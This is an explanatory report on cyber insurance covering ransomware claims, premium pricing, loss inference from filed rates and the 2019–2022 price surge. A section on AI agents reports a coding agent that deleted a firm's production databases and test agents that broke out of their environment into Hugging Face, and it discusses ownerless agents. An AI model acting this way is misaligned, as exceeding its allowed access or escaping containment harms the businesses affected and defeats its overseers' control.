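# Cyber insurance and persistent automated attacks: prices, exclusions and the limits of insurability

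## What does cyber insurance cover, and what is an ownerless AI agent?

Cyber insurance is a contract in which an insurer takes a yearly payment and covers part of an organisation's losses from computer attacks or failures. Insurers sell it as a separate policy or as an endorsement, which is a clause added to another business policy. First-party cover pays the policyholder's own costs, such as rebuilding systems and replacing income lost while they are down. Third-party cover pays claims against the policyholder by others, such as customers whose stolen data has been published.

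Insurers worldwide collected about $15.3 billion in cyber insurance premiums in 2024, double the 2020 figure, according to *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. The study cites an estimate that insurance covers only about 1% of the world's cyber losses. That percentage is very rough, since estimates of total losses run from around $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year.

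### A ransomware claim from start to finish

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files so criminals can demand money for the key. Many gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) pools more than 10,000 claims that insurers supplied for incidents between 2020 and 2024. Among companies with less than $2 billion in revenue, ransomware accounted for 69% of the total cost.

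Suppose a manufacturer finds its ordering system locked. Under Tokio Marine HCC's *CyberGuard Plus Policy* (2026), a specimen of the insurer's UK wording, an executive must notify the insurer in writing as soon as practicable, and no later than 60 days after discovery. The insurer does not cover legal fees the firm incurred before giving notice. The firm must submit a signed proof of loss, with calculations and documents, within 90 days.

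The manufacturer then pays the retention, the first part of the loss. The attack counts as one event with one retention, however many machines it has locked. Smaller firms in NetDiligence's data paid about $41,000 on average, and large companies paid $1.8 million. At the small end of the market, Sidlesham Parish Council's *Cyber Insurance Policy* (2025) gives an English village council £250,000 of cover with a £1,000 retention, and no retention on forensic or extortion costs.

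The insurer also pays for incident response, which includes specialists who trace how the attackers got in, lawyers who work out whom the firm must inform, and the letters and call centres that follow. Among smaller firms that had these costs, they averaged $152,000 and made up nearly half the total cost. A separate part of the policy covers restoration. Tokio Marine HCC pays to recreate data and programs as they stood just before the attack, for up to twelve months after discovery.

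Lost income is usually what makes a ransomware claim expensive. After a waiting period, eight hours in the parish council's case, the insurer covers the profit the firm would have made and fixed costs, such as payroll, that continue while sales have stopped. Under Tokio Marine HCC's wording, cover continues until the systems are working again, or could have been with reasonable speed, and then for up to 30 days while the business recovers. The schedule sets an outer limit on the whole period. An older American wording, Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management Policy* (2019), stops at 60 days even if the systems are still down. NetDiligence puts the average ransomware incident at a smaller firm at $631,000, but at $2.1 million where business stopped, including $1.4 million of lost income. Two incidents of more than $100 million each in 2022 pull those averages up. For 2024 alone, the average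 where business stopped was $1.1 million, including $751,000 of lost income.

The policy can also cover the ransom. Tokio Marine HCC pays only if it has agreed in writing beforehand, and the insured firm must first make reasonable efforts to notify the police and the National Crime Agency. NetDiligence's advisers estimate that 15 to 20% of victims pay.

Months later, customers may sue or a regulator may open an investigation. The insurer may then appoint lawyers and conduct the defence, and it pays damages and, where the law allows, regulatory fines. If the manufacturer rejects a settlement that the insurer recommends and the claimant would accept, the insurer pays only 70% of further costs and damages. Legal fees count towards the limit, so a long defence leaves less for other costs.

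The limit is the most the insurer will pay, and a sublimit is a lower maximum for one kind of loss. If the manufacturer had bought $1 million of cover with a $40,000 retention, and its incident cost the average $2.1 million, the manufacturer would pay the first $40,000 and the last $1.06 million, and the insurer would pay the $1 million in between. The largest business interruption claim in the *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026) from At-Bay, a US cyber insurer, reached the customer's $5 million limit, though the true cost was probably much higher.

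Large companies bear a much larger share of their losses than small ones. Insurers' payouts covered 69% of incident costs at the smaller firms in NetDiligence's data and 27% at the large ones. The British retailer Marks & Spencer suffered a cyberattack in April 2025. Its *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) show £131.3 million of incident-related costs and £100 million from insurers. The company had earlier estimated its lost operating profit at about £300 million, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Any measure of cyber losses based on insurers' payments therefore falls well below the real cost, especially for large companies.

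### Premiums, rates and who holds the risk

The premium is what a policyholder pays, and the rate is the price per unit of cover. A firm that pays $10,000 for $1 million of cover pays a rate of 1%. If it buys $2 million of cover the next year for $16,000, its premium rises by 60% while its rate falls to 0.8%. For the same reason, a market's total premiums are a poor guide to price on their own. The rating agency Fitch found that US cyber premiums grew nearly 11% in 2025 because insurers sold more policies, even though prices softened, according to Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026). AM Best, another rating agency, called the total basically flat, because the insurer Beazley had moved a block of existing business into the US from offshore.

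The loss ratio is claims incurred divided by premiums earned. AM Best put it at 53% for US cyber insurance in 2025, as reported in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). The other 47% of premiums had to cover salaries, brokers' commissions and profit.

Insurers also buy insurance for their own losses, which is called reinsurance. For example, an insurer that collects $100 million in premiums might pass $50 million to a reinsurer, which then pays half of every claim. The trade site Beinsure estimates that insurers pass on roughly half of all cyber premiums, so reinsurers' willingness to cover cyber risk matters nearly as much as insurers' own.

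Cover is "silent" when a policy neither names nor excludes a cause of loss, which can make it unclear whether the policy covers that cause. For example, a factory's property policy may cover damage in general without mentioning malware, leaving the factory and its insurer to dispute the claim if malware stops production. NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, caused this problem on a large scale. About 85% of the insured losses came from claims on property policies that neither included nor excluded cyberattacks, according to figures from the reinsurer Swiss Re cited by Currat and colleagues.

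Affirmative cover names the cause of loss it insures. From January 2027, for example, the US insurer Cowbell will sell small businesses a policy that pays when an AI agent exceeds its authority or exposes data, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Most cover for AI, though, is still unstated, as cover for malware often was before NotPetya. Currat and colleagues note that most cyber policies do not yet exclude AI, and that insurers have begun to talk of "silent AI".

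### Three kinds of attack

AI can play a part in an attack in ways that differ in who, if anyone, stands behind the software.

In the most familiar case, a criminal chooses the victims and collects the money, and uses AI tools to write phishing emails or search for a way in. This is already routine. The EU's cybersecurity agency found some use of AI in more than 80% of the phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025, and the security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more AI-enabled attacks in 2025 than the year before. Currat and colleagues cite both figures. Such counts depend on detecting AI's part in an attack, which is hard. Daniel Roth, who heads North American cyber claims at the insurer AXA XL, told a conference that insurers may never know for sure whether AI was involved in a breach, according to Fakti.bg's *Insurers argue over who will bear the risk of artificial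 intelligence*.

A different case is an AI agent that exceeds its instructions but has a known developer or operator. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) opens with a coding agent that deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS Software in April 2026. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) describes how, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Nobody ordered the harm in the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI could stop the agents, explain what they had done and answer a lawsuit.

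An ownerless AI agent is an AI system that acts on computer networks with no person or organisation controlling it or answering for it. One might arise if an agent copied itself onto machines beyond its operator's reach, or if criminals released one and it kept running after their arrest. By 2026, there were documented cases of criminals using AI tools and of agents overstepping their instructions, but ownerless agents remain an open question, as does how cyber insurance would treat them.

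Ownership matters to an insurer because, once it has paid a claim, it takes over the policyholder's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. That right is worth something against a software company with assets but very little against a ransomware gang in another country, so an ownerless agent is not much worse than a gang in this respect. The larger difference may be how long the attacks last, since a gang can lose interest, take a payment and leave, or go to prison, while an ownerless agent might do none of these. Insurers are still asking whether an autonomous system fits their policies' definition of an attacker, and who is liable for what it does, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026).

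### Steady losses and single events

Epidemiologists call a disease endemic when it is always present in a population at a fairly constant level. By analogy, endemic attacks continue at a steady, high rate, unlike a single large event. Much of today's cybercrime already looks like this to insurers. Coalition, a cyber insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders, recorded a claims rate of 1.54% in 2025 and an average claim of $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). The expected cost is therefore about $1,790 per policy, or $179 million a year from some 1,540 claims on 100,000 policies. If next year is similar, the insurer can cover this cost by spreading it across all its customers' premiums. At a loss ratio of 53%, it would collect about $337 million in premiums.

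The same losses could instead all fall in one year, with no claims for nine years and then 15,400 at once in the tenth because of a flaw in software that many customers share. The yearly average would not change, but the tenth year would cost about $1.8 billion, more than five times that year's premiums. An insurer that had not set money aside or bought enough reinsurance would fail, and its customers' claims would go unpaid.

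Insurers therefore handle steady losses mainly through the price and the retention, and use limits, exclusions and reinsurance when one cause could hit many policyholders at once. According to Currat and colleagues, the industry's main difficulty is cloud outages, widely exploited flaws and destructive malware, not "average ransomware".

Ownerless AI agents could produce either pattern. They might add to the daily background of break-in attempts for years, or thousands of copies of one program might use the same newly found flaw in the same week. *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the second danger for autonomous systems in general, warning that one shared platform or common vulnerability could lead to claims across many insured organisations.

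If the attacks were endemic, insurers' prices should reflect their cost, but prices may be a poor gauge. Christopher Graham, an analyst at AM Best, told Reinsurance News that the loss ratio is now rising while prices are still falling, whereas the earlier surge in ransomware pushed prices up at once. If the attacks came in waves, or insurers merely feared that they would, the price would matter less than whether cover remained available.

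## How is a cyber premium set, and what can it reveal about losses?

An insurer setting a premium starts from the expected loss, which is what it expects to pay on a policy in an average year. Expected loss is frequency (how many claims a year) multiplied by severity (the average payment per claim). The insurer then divides by its target loss ratio, the share of premiums it plans to spend on claims:

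premium = (frequency × severity) ÷ target loss ratio

If a firm has a 2% chance each year of a claim that costs the insurer $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000. At a target loss ratio of 60%, the premium is $10,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $16,700. The remaining $6,700 covers the insurer's other costs and its profit.

Some real calculations of this kind are public, because insurers in the "admitted" part of the US market must file their price lists with state regulators. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, a set of slides by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, reproduces one for small businesses. The insurer assumed a 0.20% yearly chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, so the expected loss was $99.60. It kept 35% of the premium for costs and profit, a target loss ratio of 65%, so it charged $153. Every customer paid the same price, whatever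 its industry or defences.

For larger firms, insurers usually multiply a base rate by a series of factors. In one example on the slides, a firm with up to $100 million of assets has a base rate of $5,000 for $1 million of cover. Raising the limit to $10 million multiplies the price by only about 4.8, because the insurer expects few losses to be that large. An industry factor takes 15% off for a construction firm and adds 20% for a healthcare provider. Good answers to questions about security policies can take off another 10 to 20%, and poor ones can add as much.

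The customer may pay more or less than the calculated price. Currat and colleagues, who interviewed insurers, brokers and modelling firms for their 2026 study, describe that price as only one input. Competition, the cost of reinsurance and the insurer's appetite for risk also affect the premium.

### Running the formula backwards

An outsider who sees only the $16,700 premium cannot work out how likely or how large the insurer expects claims to be. A 2% chance of a $500,000 claim gives an expected loss of $10,000, but so does a 20% chance of a $50,000 claim or a 0.2% chance of a $5 million claim. A firm with frequent small losses and a firm with a remote chance of ruin could therefore pay the same premium.

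Insurers' target loss ratios are also not public, but the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, publishes their actual ratios. In its *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market*, the 2024 ratios of the 20 largest groups range from 9% at Beazley to 96% at Starr. Those ratios would imply expected losses of about $1,500 and $16,100 on a $16,700 premium. One year's ratio depends on luck as well as pricing, so either estimate may be far from the loss the insurer expected.

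Several prices from the same insurer reveal more about losses than a single price does. *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) gives an illustrative price list in which a retailer with $50 million of revenue pays $4,964 for $1 million of cover with a $25,000 retention. Doubling the limit to $2 million raises the price to $5,619, so the second million costs $655. If the whole premium went on claims, the insurer would be estimating the chance of a loss between $1 million and $2 million at about 0.07% a year, or one year in 1,500.

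The same comparison works for retentions. Raising the retention from $25,000 to $100,000 lowers the price by $679, which implies that the insurer puts the chance of a loss reaching somewhere between those two amounts at roughly 1% a year. Together, the two price differences begin to separate frequency from severity. The smallest retention in this price list is $10,000, so comparing its prices cannot reveal anything about losses below that amount.

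### Where insurers got their numbers

A price can reveal, at most, what the insurer believed about losses. The study behind the slides, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues' *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019), examined the basis for those beliefs. The researchers collected 235 filings made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. In 56 of them, the insurer explained to the regulator how it had set its prices.

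Few insurers had much claims experience of their own. One said it had received no claims in three years. Another took its claim frequencies from surveys, including a 2011 survey of computer crime, and based its severities partly on a 2003 business journal. A third used ten years of trends from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers mismanagement of employee pension plans and similar funds, reasoning that the limits were similar. Many relied on their underwriters' judgement or on competitors' prices. One insurer analysed its main competitors' rates, which the slides describe as using "someone else's guess".

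Romanosky and colleagues also found 69 distinct price lists. Nineteen charged a flat rate, in a few cases adjusted for a broad hazard group. The other 50 used a base rate, and 39 of those adjusted it for the firm's security. So most insurers tried to distinguish safer firms from riskier ones, but they had little loss data for checking the size of the adjustments.

### Inferring losses from 6,828 prices

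Woods and colleagues took price comparison much further. They gathered price lists from 26 insurers' filings in California between 2008 and 2018, and calculated the price under each list for a hypothetical retailer with $50 million of revenue, at every combination of limit and retention on offer. This gave them 6,828 prices for cyber liability cover.

The researchers assumed that each premium equals the insurer's expected payment, after the retention and up to the limit. They picked a curve for how likely losses of each size are, calculated the premiums it implied, and measured how much these differed from the filed premiums. A search program then adjusted the curve repeatedly until the gap stopped shrinking. They did this with six families of curve for each price list and kept the best fit. The family that fit best overall still missed the filed premiums by 22% on average.

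Finally, they averaged the 26 winning curves. The study's name refers to the statistician Francis Galton's finding that visitors to a country fair could together estimate the weight of an ox by averaging their guesses. The averaged curve gives the retailer a 2.3% chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million, and an expected loss of $428,000 a year.

The 2.3% is plausible, but the $428,000 expected loss is hard to believe. It is around 60 times the average base premium across the 26 insurers, which was about $7,200. Nearly all of it comes from losses far larger than the policies covered. An insurer with a $5 million limit pays the same whether the loss is $6 million or $6 billion, so its prices contain no information about the difference, and the fitted curve has to extrapolate. One price list happened to fit a curve with a very long tail. That curve's estimate for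 losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, for a shop with $50 million of revenue, supplies 54% of the total. Losses below $10 million contribute only about $30,000, according to the study's table.

Woods and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest leaving out the outlier or capping the largest losses. They also note that counting the whole premium as claims overstates losses, which can be corrected by multiplying by the loss ratio.

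A harder problem is that many insurers had copied from one another, as Romanosky and colleagues found. Averaging works best when people guess independently, so the 26 price lists may reflect far fewer than 26 separate opinions. If the insurers shared a mistake, averaging would not remove it. Something like this seems to have happened with ransomware. Woods and colleagues scaled the liability curve by the price of ransomware cover and got an expected ransomware loss of $64,000 a year, about a seventh of the liability figure. Yet ransomware went on to account for most of the incident costs at the smaller firms in NetDiligence's data. The filed prices reflected what insurers expected before ransomware claims surged and they raised their rates.

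Filed prices can also stay the same for years. One insurer in the sample left its price unchanged for nine years, then cut it by more than 40%. The filings cover only part of the market. In 2024, admitted insurers wrote $2.7 billion of about $9.1 billion in US cyber premiums, according to NAIC. The rest came from surplus lines insurers, which do not have to publish their formulas.

### What newer evidence adds

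Insurers have far more claims data than they had in 2018, but Currat and colleagues could not tell whether the gaps in that data lead insurers to charge too much or too little. Some people they cite think insurers add a large margin for uncertainty. Others think prices are too low because no truly systemic cyber event has happened yet. Past claims also go out of date quickly as attackers change their methods.

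Modern premiums also include a charge for catastrophes. Multiplying frequency by severity tends to understate the danger of many claims arriving together, so insurers also simulate events such as a long cloud outage. They buy most of these simulations from three specialist vendors, whose models can produce different results for the same set of policies. A premium may therefore rise because a vendor has revised its model, even if attacks have not changed.

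For the largest events, insurers may have no reliable number to put into the formula. The reinsurer Gen Re illustrates this with two urns of 20 marbles each. In the first, one marble is amber, so a bet that pays $100 for drawing amber has a fair price of $5. In the second, nobody can make out the colours, so the fair price could be anything from nothing to $100. Gen Re argues that much of the risk of extreme AI and cyber losses resembles the second urn. Insurers still charge for such events, but that part of the premium reflects judgement more than measurement.

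Prices may not closely track differences in security. Insurers expect customers to meet a minimum security standard, but Currat and colleagues heard in interviews that firms exceeding it get little benefit. Total premiums can also move in the opposite direction from claims. In 2024, the number of US cyber claims rose by almost 40%, while domestic insurers' premiums fell by 2.3% because rates had begun to fall.

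### Where the 1% figure comes from

The estimate that insurance covers about 1% of cyber losses is not reliable enough to calculate total losses by multiplying insurers' payments by 100. Currat and colleagues took it from a 2023 report by the Global Federation of Insurance Associations, a trade body, which put the uninsured share at 99%. Zurich's *Cyber Metrics for Key Decision-Makers* (2025) repeats the 1% and puts uninsured losses at $0.9 trillion. Together, those figures imply total losses of about $909 billion and insured losses of about $9 billion.

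The $9 billion in claims is consistent with a 60% loss ratio on the $15.3 billion of premiums that insurers collected worldwide in 2024, which gives about $9.2 billion. The estimate of total losses is much less certain, and it is near the bottom of the published range. If losses were $10 trillion, towards the top of that range, the same claims would cover only 0.09% of them.

Estimates of total losses differ partly because indirect costs, such as damage to a firm's reputation or to its customers' supply chains, are hard to measure. Some totals leave out accidental failures, which cyber policies may cover. Many depend on surveys, and Woods and colleagues cite research showing that a few very large answers can dominate a survey's result. The 1% figure is good evidence that most losses are uninsured, but it can't be used to track change, because losses could double without the ratio reliably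 showing it.

### Losses that never reach the price

Much of the missing 99% falls on firms with no cyber policy. Currat and colleagues cite estimates by the reinsurer Swiss Re that 60 to 70% of large companies in North America and Europe buy cyber cover, compared with 10 to 20% of small and medium-sized ones. Insured firms are probably a poor guide to the rest, because insurers turn away applicants with weak security, so uninsured firms may well suffer more attacks for their size.

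Households are mostly outside the market too. In *Insurance vs Digital Harm*, Jain, Hrle and Woods examined 50 American and British policies, 26 of them for home insurance. The home policies typically covered devices lost to conventional causes, such as a laptop destroyed by fire, but excluded losses from viruses and hacking, such as money stolen from a bank account through that laptop. Specialised personal cyber policies exist, and Jain, Hrle and colleagues (2025) found 24 to study in the two countries, but they remain a small part of the market.

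Premiums also leave out losses that policies exclude. Of the 67 policies whose wording Romanosky and colleagues analysed, more than half excluded war, military action or terrorism, and almost half excluded extortion or ransom. A few excluded malware and intrusions that were not aimed at the policyholder, which could rule out many automated attacks. Few cyber insurers cover theft directly, and those that do usually set low sublimits and high retentions, according to Currat and colleagues. When a fraudster tricks an employee into sending money without breaking into any system, the loss may belong under a separate crime policy.

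Spending on defence can even make the premium fall while the threat grows. Suppose the firm paying $16,700 faces more attacks and hires a monitoring service for $40,000 a year, which cuts its chance of a claim from 2% to 1%. Its premium falls to about $8,300, but its total bill rises to $48,300. Anyone watching only the premium would think the threat had halved. Data on security spending would correct this impression, but insurers rarely collect it. Of the 34 security questionnaires that Romanosky and colleagues examined, only one included a question about how much the applicant spent on security.

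For endemic attacks, the most important losses missing from the premium are those that fall within the retention. Suppose the same firm has a $25,000 retention, and AI agents begin stealing about $5,000 from it ten times a year. The insurer treats each theft as a separate event, so it pays nothing. One theft in a thousand costs $75,000 instead, and the insurer pays $50,000 of that.

| | Before the thefts | With the thefts |
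|---|---|---|
| Firm's expected losses per year | $10,500 | $61,200 |
| Insurer's expected payments per year | $10,000 | $10,500 |
| Premium at a 60% target loss ratio | $16,700 | $17,500 |

The firm's losses rise almost sixfold, but its premium rises by 5%. Across 100,000 such firms, the thefts would cost about $5.1 billion a year, of which insurers would pay $50 million. A 5% premium increase would not stand out from ordinary market movements.

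The premium depends heavily on how the policy counts events. If the insurer treated a year's thefts as one event, perhaps because the same program carried them all out, the firm would pay one retention instead of ten. The insurer's expected payments would rise to about $35,700 and the premium to about $59,500. The thefts would then more than triple the price, but they would barely change it if each counted as a separate event.

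An insurer might also learn of the thefts from the questionnaires, almost all of which asked about past security incidents. An underwriter who heard of ten thefts in a year could raise the price or refuse to renew. This works only if the firm notices the thefts and reports them accurately.

Claims that insurers close without paying may also offer evidence about losses. US insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without payment in 2024 and 9,941 with payment, according to NAIC. Of the unpaid claims, 10,802 were on excess policies, which pay only once another policy's limit has run out. The other 17,753 still amounted to nearly twice the number of paid claims. Some were presumably for losses below the retention, but the counts do not separate those from claims that insurers rejected or customers dropped.

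## Why did ransomware send prices up between 2019 and 2022?

Before 2019, most cyber insurance losses came from data breaches and the resulting privacy lawsuits, according to Tokio Marine HCC's *Cyber Market Report 2024* (2024). The business was profitable. NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2022) gives an average loss ratio of 32% in 2017 and 35% in 2018 for the 20 largest US insurance groups. Then ransomware claims surged, and by the end of 2022 the same cover cost about three times as much as three years earlier. The episode is probably the clearest test so far of whether premiums follow a lasting rise in attacks.

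### How the crime changed

Early ransomware gangs only locked files, so a firm with good backups could restore its systems and refuse to pay. *Cyber Insurance*, a 2021 publication by the broker Howden, describes two later developments. Developers began selling ready-made ransomware kits, which let criminals with little technical skill run attacks, so claims became more frequent. Then, in the second half of 2020, gangs adopted "double extortion", adding the threat to publish stolen data. Backups can't prevent publication, so claims also became more expensive.

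Gangs also spent longer inside networks before striking, and pursued larger firms that held sensitive data. The average US ransom payment rose from $43,600 in 2019 to $169,500 in 2020 and $220,300 in the first quarter of 2021, according to figures Howden collected. The average victim's downtime grew from 15 to 23 days in the year to that quarter, which increased claims for lost income. The largest ransom NAIC knew of was just under $40 million, which an insurer paid after it was attacked.

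The size of the increase in attacks is less certain. NAIC's report on 2020 cites one source for a 62% rise in ransomware attacks since 2019 and another for a 400% rise in 2020 alone. Claims are better evidence than counts of attacks. On standalone US cyber policies, reported first-party claims were nearly nine times higher in 2020 than in 2015, and Howden found that the number of these claims per 100 policies had also risen steeply.

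### How far prices rose, and when

The premiums in the table below are NAIC's figures for insurers based in the United States. The loss ratios are NAIC's averages for the 20 largest groups, except those for 2022, which come from AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report*. The rate changes come from Marsh, the largest broker of US business insurance, which compares what its clients pay at renewal with what they paid a year before. Insurance Journal reported the 2020 rate change, and the 2021 one is from Marsh's *Global insurance markets*.

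| Year | US direct premiums | Average premium per policy | Loss ratio | Change in US rates, fourth quarter on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.26 billion | $682 | 45% | Global prices stable until late in the year (Howden) |
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | $685 | 67% | +17% |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | $1,288 | 66% | +130% |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | $1,856 | 43% standalone, 48% packaged | +28% |

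The average premium is total premiums divided by the number of policies. It is low because most policies provide a small amount of cyber cover packaged with other business insurance.

The yearly rate changes compound. A firm that paid $10,000 in late 2019, and whose rate changed by Marsh's average each year, would have paid $11,700 for the same amount of cover in late 2020, about $26,900 in late 2021 and about $34,400 in late 2022.

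The quarterly figures showing when price increases peaked come from Marsh's publications and from reports on its index in Insurance Journal (2021), Insurance Insider US's *Marsh US pricing index rises by 14% in Q3* and Brink News' *Global Insurance Pricing Increases in First Quarter 2022*.

| Change in US cyber rates on a year earlier | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
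|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35% | 56% | 96% | 130% |
| 2022 | 110% | about 60% | 48% | 28% |

Yearly increases in cyber insurance prices peaked in the last quarter of 2021. *Statement of Timothy L. Marlin* (Marlin, 2022), a Marsh executive's testimony to a US government advisory council, gives the highest monthly figure as 133%, in December 2021. Prices themselves kept rising after that, although The Record's *After a sharp rise, cyber insurance rates show signs of stabilizing* describes December 2021 as their peak. Marsh's clients were still paying 28% more in late 2022 than a year earlier. A later Howden analysis, which NAIC cites, puts the peak in global prices in mid-2022.

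Individual firms' increases varied widely around these averages. In Latin America, Marsh's clients paid 40% more on average in the fourth quarter of 2021, but some paid over 400% more. Marlin testified that even clients without losses saw increases. A doubled premium in 2021 was therefore weak evidence that a firm's own risk had doubled.

### The delay between claims and prices

In 2020, the average loss ratio rose by 22 percentage points, while the average premium per policy rose by only 0.38%. Total premiums grew 22% that year because insurers sold 21% more policies. The average premium was therefore a poor measure of the change in cyber risk.

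The correction came in 2021, when the average premium rose by 88%. Part of that increase came from a change in what customers bought, as the number of packaged policies fell and the number of more expensive standalone policies rose by nearly a third. The average standalone premium rose by about 48%. Marsh's rates rose faster than that, probably in part because many firms were buying less cover.

On the yearly figures, prices lagged claims by about a year. The quarterly figures show a similar lag. Howden dates the marked shift towards ransomware to early 2020. Three quarters after that shift, US rates were rising by 17% a year, and the increases peaked seven quarters after it. If the surge began in 2019, as Tokio Marine HCC says, the delay was longer.

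Insurers may have delayed raising prices partly because they were unsure whether 2020 was just an unlucky year. In France, the loss ratio reached 167% in 2020, but Howden notes that it would have been broadly stable without four large claims. An insurer that raised its prices after every bad year would lose customers to competitors that kept theirs steadier.

The delay would have been longer if cyber policies ran for more than a year. Nearly every customer has to renew within twelve months, so an insurer can change the price for all of them within that time. Insurers also learn the cost of ransomware claims quickly, because a victim knows about the attack at once and most of the bills arrive within months, whereas a lawsuit over stolen data can take years to settle. Tokio Marine HCC's report describes cyber insurance before the surge as a "medium tail" line, meaning that insurers waited some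 time to learn what a year's claims would cost. By 2021, Howden was calling it "short-tail".

Even so, higher prices take time to improve the loss ratio, because it counts only earned premiums. Suppose an insurer doubles its rates on 1 January 2021, and its customers' renewal dates fall evenly through the year. Its sales for 2021 double, but a customer who renews in July has used only half of the new policy by the end of December. The insurer has therefore earned only half of the extra premium by then.

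In the US market, premiums sold rose 75% in 2021, but premiums earned rose only about 48%, from $2.43 billion to $3.6 billion. Since the loss ratio hardly moved, claims costs must have risen about as much as premiums earned. *Best's Market Segment Report* (AM Best, 2022) found that the number of claims grew by only 16%, so the average claim probably cost about a quarter more than in 2020.

### Scarcity and fear of larger events

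Prices also rose because insurers offered less cover while demand grew. In the first quarter of 2020, 10% of US brokers in a survey that Howden cites said insurers were offering less cyber cover. A year later, 73% said so, and more than 90% reported rising demand. A market with rising prices and narrower cover is called a hard market.

Rising rates can reduce the supply of cover. If rates double, an insurer that plans to collect $100 million in cyber premiums will reach that total after selling half as much cover. Howden found that insurers were using up their yearly premium allowances early for this reason. Reinsurers were pulling back at the same time.

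Insurers worried about accumulation, which is the total an insurer could owe if one cause hit many of its customers. Marlin listed six pressures on the market, including ransomware, accumulation, and shared dependence on the same cloud providers and software. He pointed to flaws and breaches in products that thousands of firms used, including SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange and Log4j. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 added to the concern, according to Insurance Journal's report on Marsh's index for that quarter.

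Nobody outside the insurers can tell how much of the 130% increase was for ransomware claims already paid, how much was for scarcity and how much was for a catastrophe that had not happened. Howden adds that cyber insurance had been underpriced for part of the previous decade, although the loss ratios of 32% and 35% suggest that this was clear only in hindsight, because premiums were high enough for the claims insurers had seen.

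### Less cover for more money

Insurers also reduced the cover they offered. Marsh's *Global Insurance Market Index Q1 2021* found that most had cut the cover they offered any one customer to between $5 million and $10 million, and that many would not quote at all for hospitals, manufacturers, schools or public bodies. Later in 2021, limits often fell to between $1 million and $3 million, even for existing customers, according to NAIC. A firm that wanted to keep $10 million of cover had to stack policies from several insurers. The upper layers are normally cheaper, but by 2021 NAIC was reporting that insurers charged almost as much for them as for the first.

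Many firms bought less cover as prices rose. Howden Re (2026), the reinsurance arm of the broker Howden, found that the stacks of policies firms buy shrank in 2021 and 2022. In Britain, Marsh's *UK cyber insurance H1 2022 trends* found that average limits fell in every industry in the first half of 2022.

Ransomware cover shrank the most. Insurers added sublimits for it, and some introduced coinsurance, under which the policyholder pays a fixed share of every loss above the retention. Retentions also rose, either because insurers required it or because firms accepted a higher retention to keep the premium down.

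Suppose a firm pays $50,000 for a $5 million policy with a $50,000 retention. If a ransomware attack costs it $3 million, the insurer pays $2.95 million. At renewal, the premium doubles to $100,000, the retention rises to $250,000, and the insurer adds 50% coinsurance and a $1 million sublimit for ransomware. The same loss would now exceed the retention by $2.75 million. The insurer's half would be $1.375 million, but the sublimit caps its payment at $1 million.

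| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Insurer pays | $2.95 million | $1 million |
| Firm pays | $50,000 | $2 million |

The price per million dollars of cover has doubled, but for this attack the firm pays almost six times as much premium for each dollar it would receive. An index that compares only premiums and overall limits would not capture most of this change, so the published rate increases probably understate how much more expensive ransomware cover became.

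### The security insurers began to require

Insurers also started to refuse customers whose defences they thought too weak. Marlin told the council that Marsh promoted 12 security controls to its clients, and that insurers focused on five:

- Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. Insurers cared most about remote access and administrators' accounts.
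- Endpoint detection and response, software that continuously monitors computers for signs of an attack and helps staff react.
- Encrypted backups, kept secure and regularly tested.
- Privileged access management, which gives employees only the access their jobs require.
- Filters that block malicious emails and websites.

Some of these became minimum requirements for getting a policy. A firm without them could sometimes still get cover, but with coinsurance, restricted ransomware cover or outright exclusions. Underwriters also stopped relying only on applicants' answers. The NAIC found that they had begun using tools to assess applicants' networks, and Marsh reported that many leading insurers had hired technical experts.

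### Did the controls reduce claims?

The controls address known weaknesses. Howden notes that Colonial Pipeline, the US fuel company that a ransomware gang attacked in May 2021, did not have multi-factor authentication in place. Marlin compared insurers' requirements to the sprinklers that fire insurers demanded after studying fire losses, and said that cyber insurers had similarly chosen their controls by analysing claims. But he did not give the results of that analysis, and Marsh made money by selling the policies.

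AM Best credits the 2022 improvement in loss ratios to rate increases, tighter underwriting and fewer ransomware attacks, but rate increases alone could account for most of it. If US insurers earned about $5.8 billion in premiums in 2022, allowing for the usual delay between selling policies and earning the premiums, claims cost them roughly $2.6 billion, slightly more than the $2.4 billion or so in 2021. The loss ratio fell because premiums grew by around 60% while claims costs hardly grew.

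Still, growth in claims costs had slowed to nearly 50% in 2021. Cuts in cover would have contributed to this without preventing any attacks. So would turning away firms with weak security, because their losses still harmed the economy but no longer appeared in insurers' figures. The NAIC thought stricter terms and more careful selection of customers probably explained the better loss ratios in 2021. It also reported that ransomware losses had become less frequent as policyholders improved their security, which had reassured some reinsurers.

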